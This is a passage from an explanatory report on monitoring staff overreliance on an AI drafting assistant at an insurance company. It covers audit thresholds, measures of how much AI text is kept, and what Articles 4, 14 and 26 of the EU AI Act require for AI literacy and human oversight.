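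| Serious errors and near misses | As they happen | One serious error, or three similar near misses in a month | Review the cases within a day and pause the feature if necessary |
| Staff accuracy without drafts | 20 questions each, every six months | It falls by 5 points | Schedule regular work without the assistant |

The limit for acceptance of wrong drafts is 15 points above the starting level because that is roughly the margin of error for the difference between two such audits. With a lower limit, the company would often send staff back to training because of chance variation. If acceptance rises by ten points in two audits in a row, the company should act anyway.

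Before scheduling retraining, the company should review a few of the accepted errors, in case the cause is a change in the assistant or missing policy passages. New staff and people returning from a long absence should go through onboarding whatever the averages are.

Staff often rewrite part of an AI draft instead of accepting or rejecting all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. A reviewer still has to check what changed, because correcting one wrong date may matter more than rewriting three paragraphs. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest tracking how often users verify output, for instance by opening its sources. If staff check less but accept just as much, the company can investigate before the next audit.

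### What the EU AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act relate directly to automation bias. The Act distinguishes deployers, who use an AI system in their work, from providers, who develop the system or have it developed, and sell it or put it into service under their own name.

Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to providers and deployers, whatever the risk of the system. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced its wording with effect from 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They have to consider people's knowledge and experience, the context in which they will use the AI, and the people it will affect. The previous version required measures to ensure, as far as possible,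 a sufficient level of literacy. The new version "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy".

Article 14, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, among other things, understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly, override it, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

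The 2026 regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the date from which it applies:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For products in the second row, the Commission may limit some requirements, including Article 14, where other EU safety law already gives equal protection.

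Hunter and colleagues cite Article 14 and suggest that the law might require organisations to test for overreliance. Article 14 doesn't prescribe such a test or set a maximum rate of accepted errors. A notice about automation bias might formally make people aware of it, but the experiments with warnings suggest that it may not change what they do.

Useful evidence for Article 4 would include the training material for each role, records of who completed it, practice results and the dates of updates. A company doesn't have to show that everyone passed a test, though results would help show that its measures suit its staff. The Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

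For Article 14, a provider could keep the results of trials in which people like the intended users caught wrong outputs and accepted right ones, and evidence that these people could override the system in the time available. A deployer could add its audits, records of who had authority to overrule the AI, and the changes it made when users accepted wrong outputs more often. The insurance company's drafting assistant for home and travel policies probably isn't high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply. An AI that sets prices for individual life or health insurance customers is on the Annex III list, and its provider would also need evidence for Article 14.
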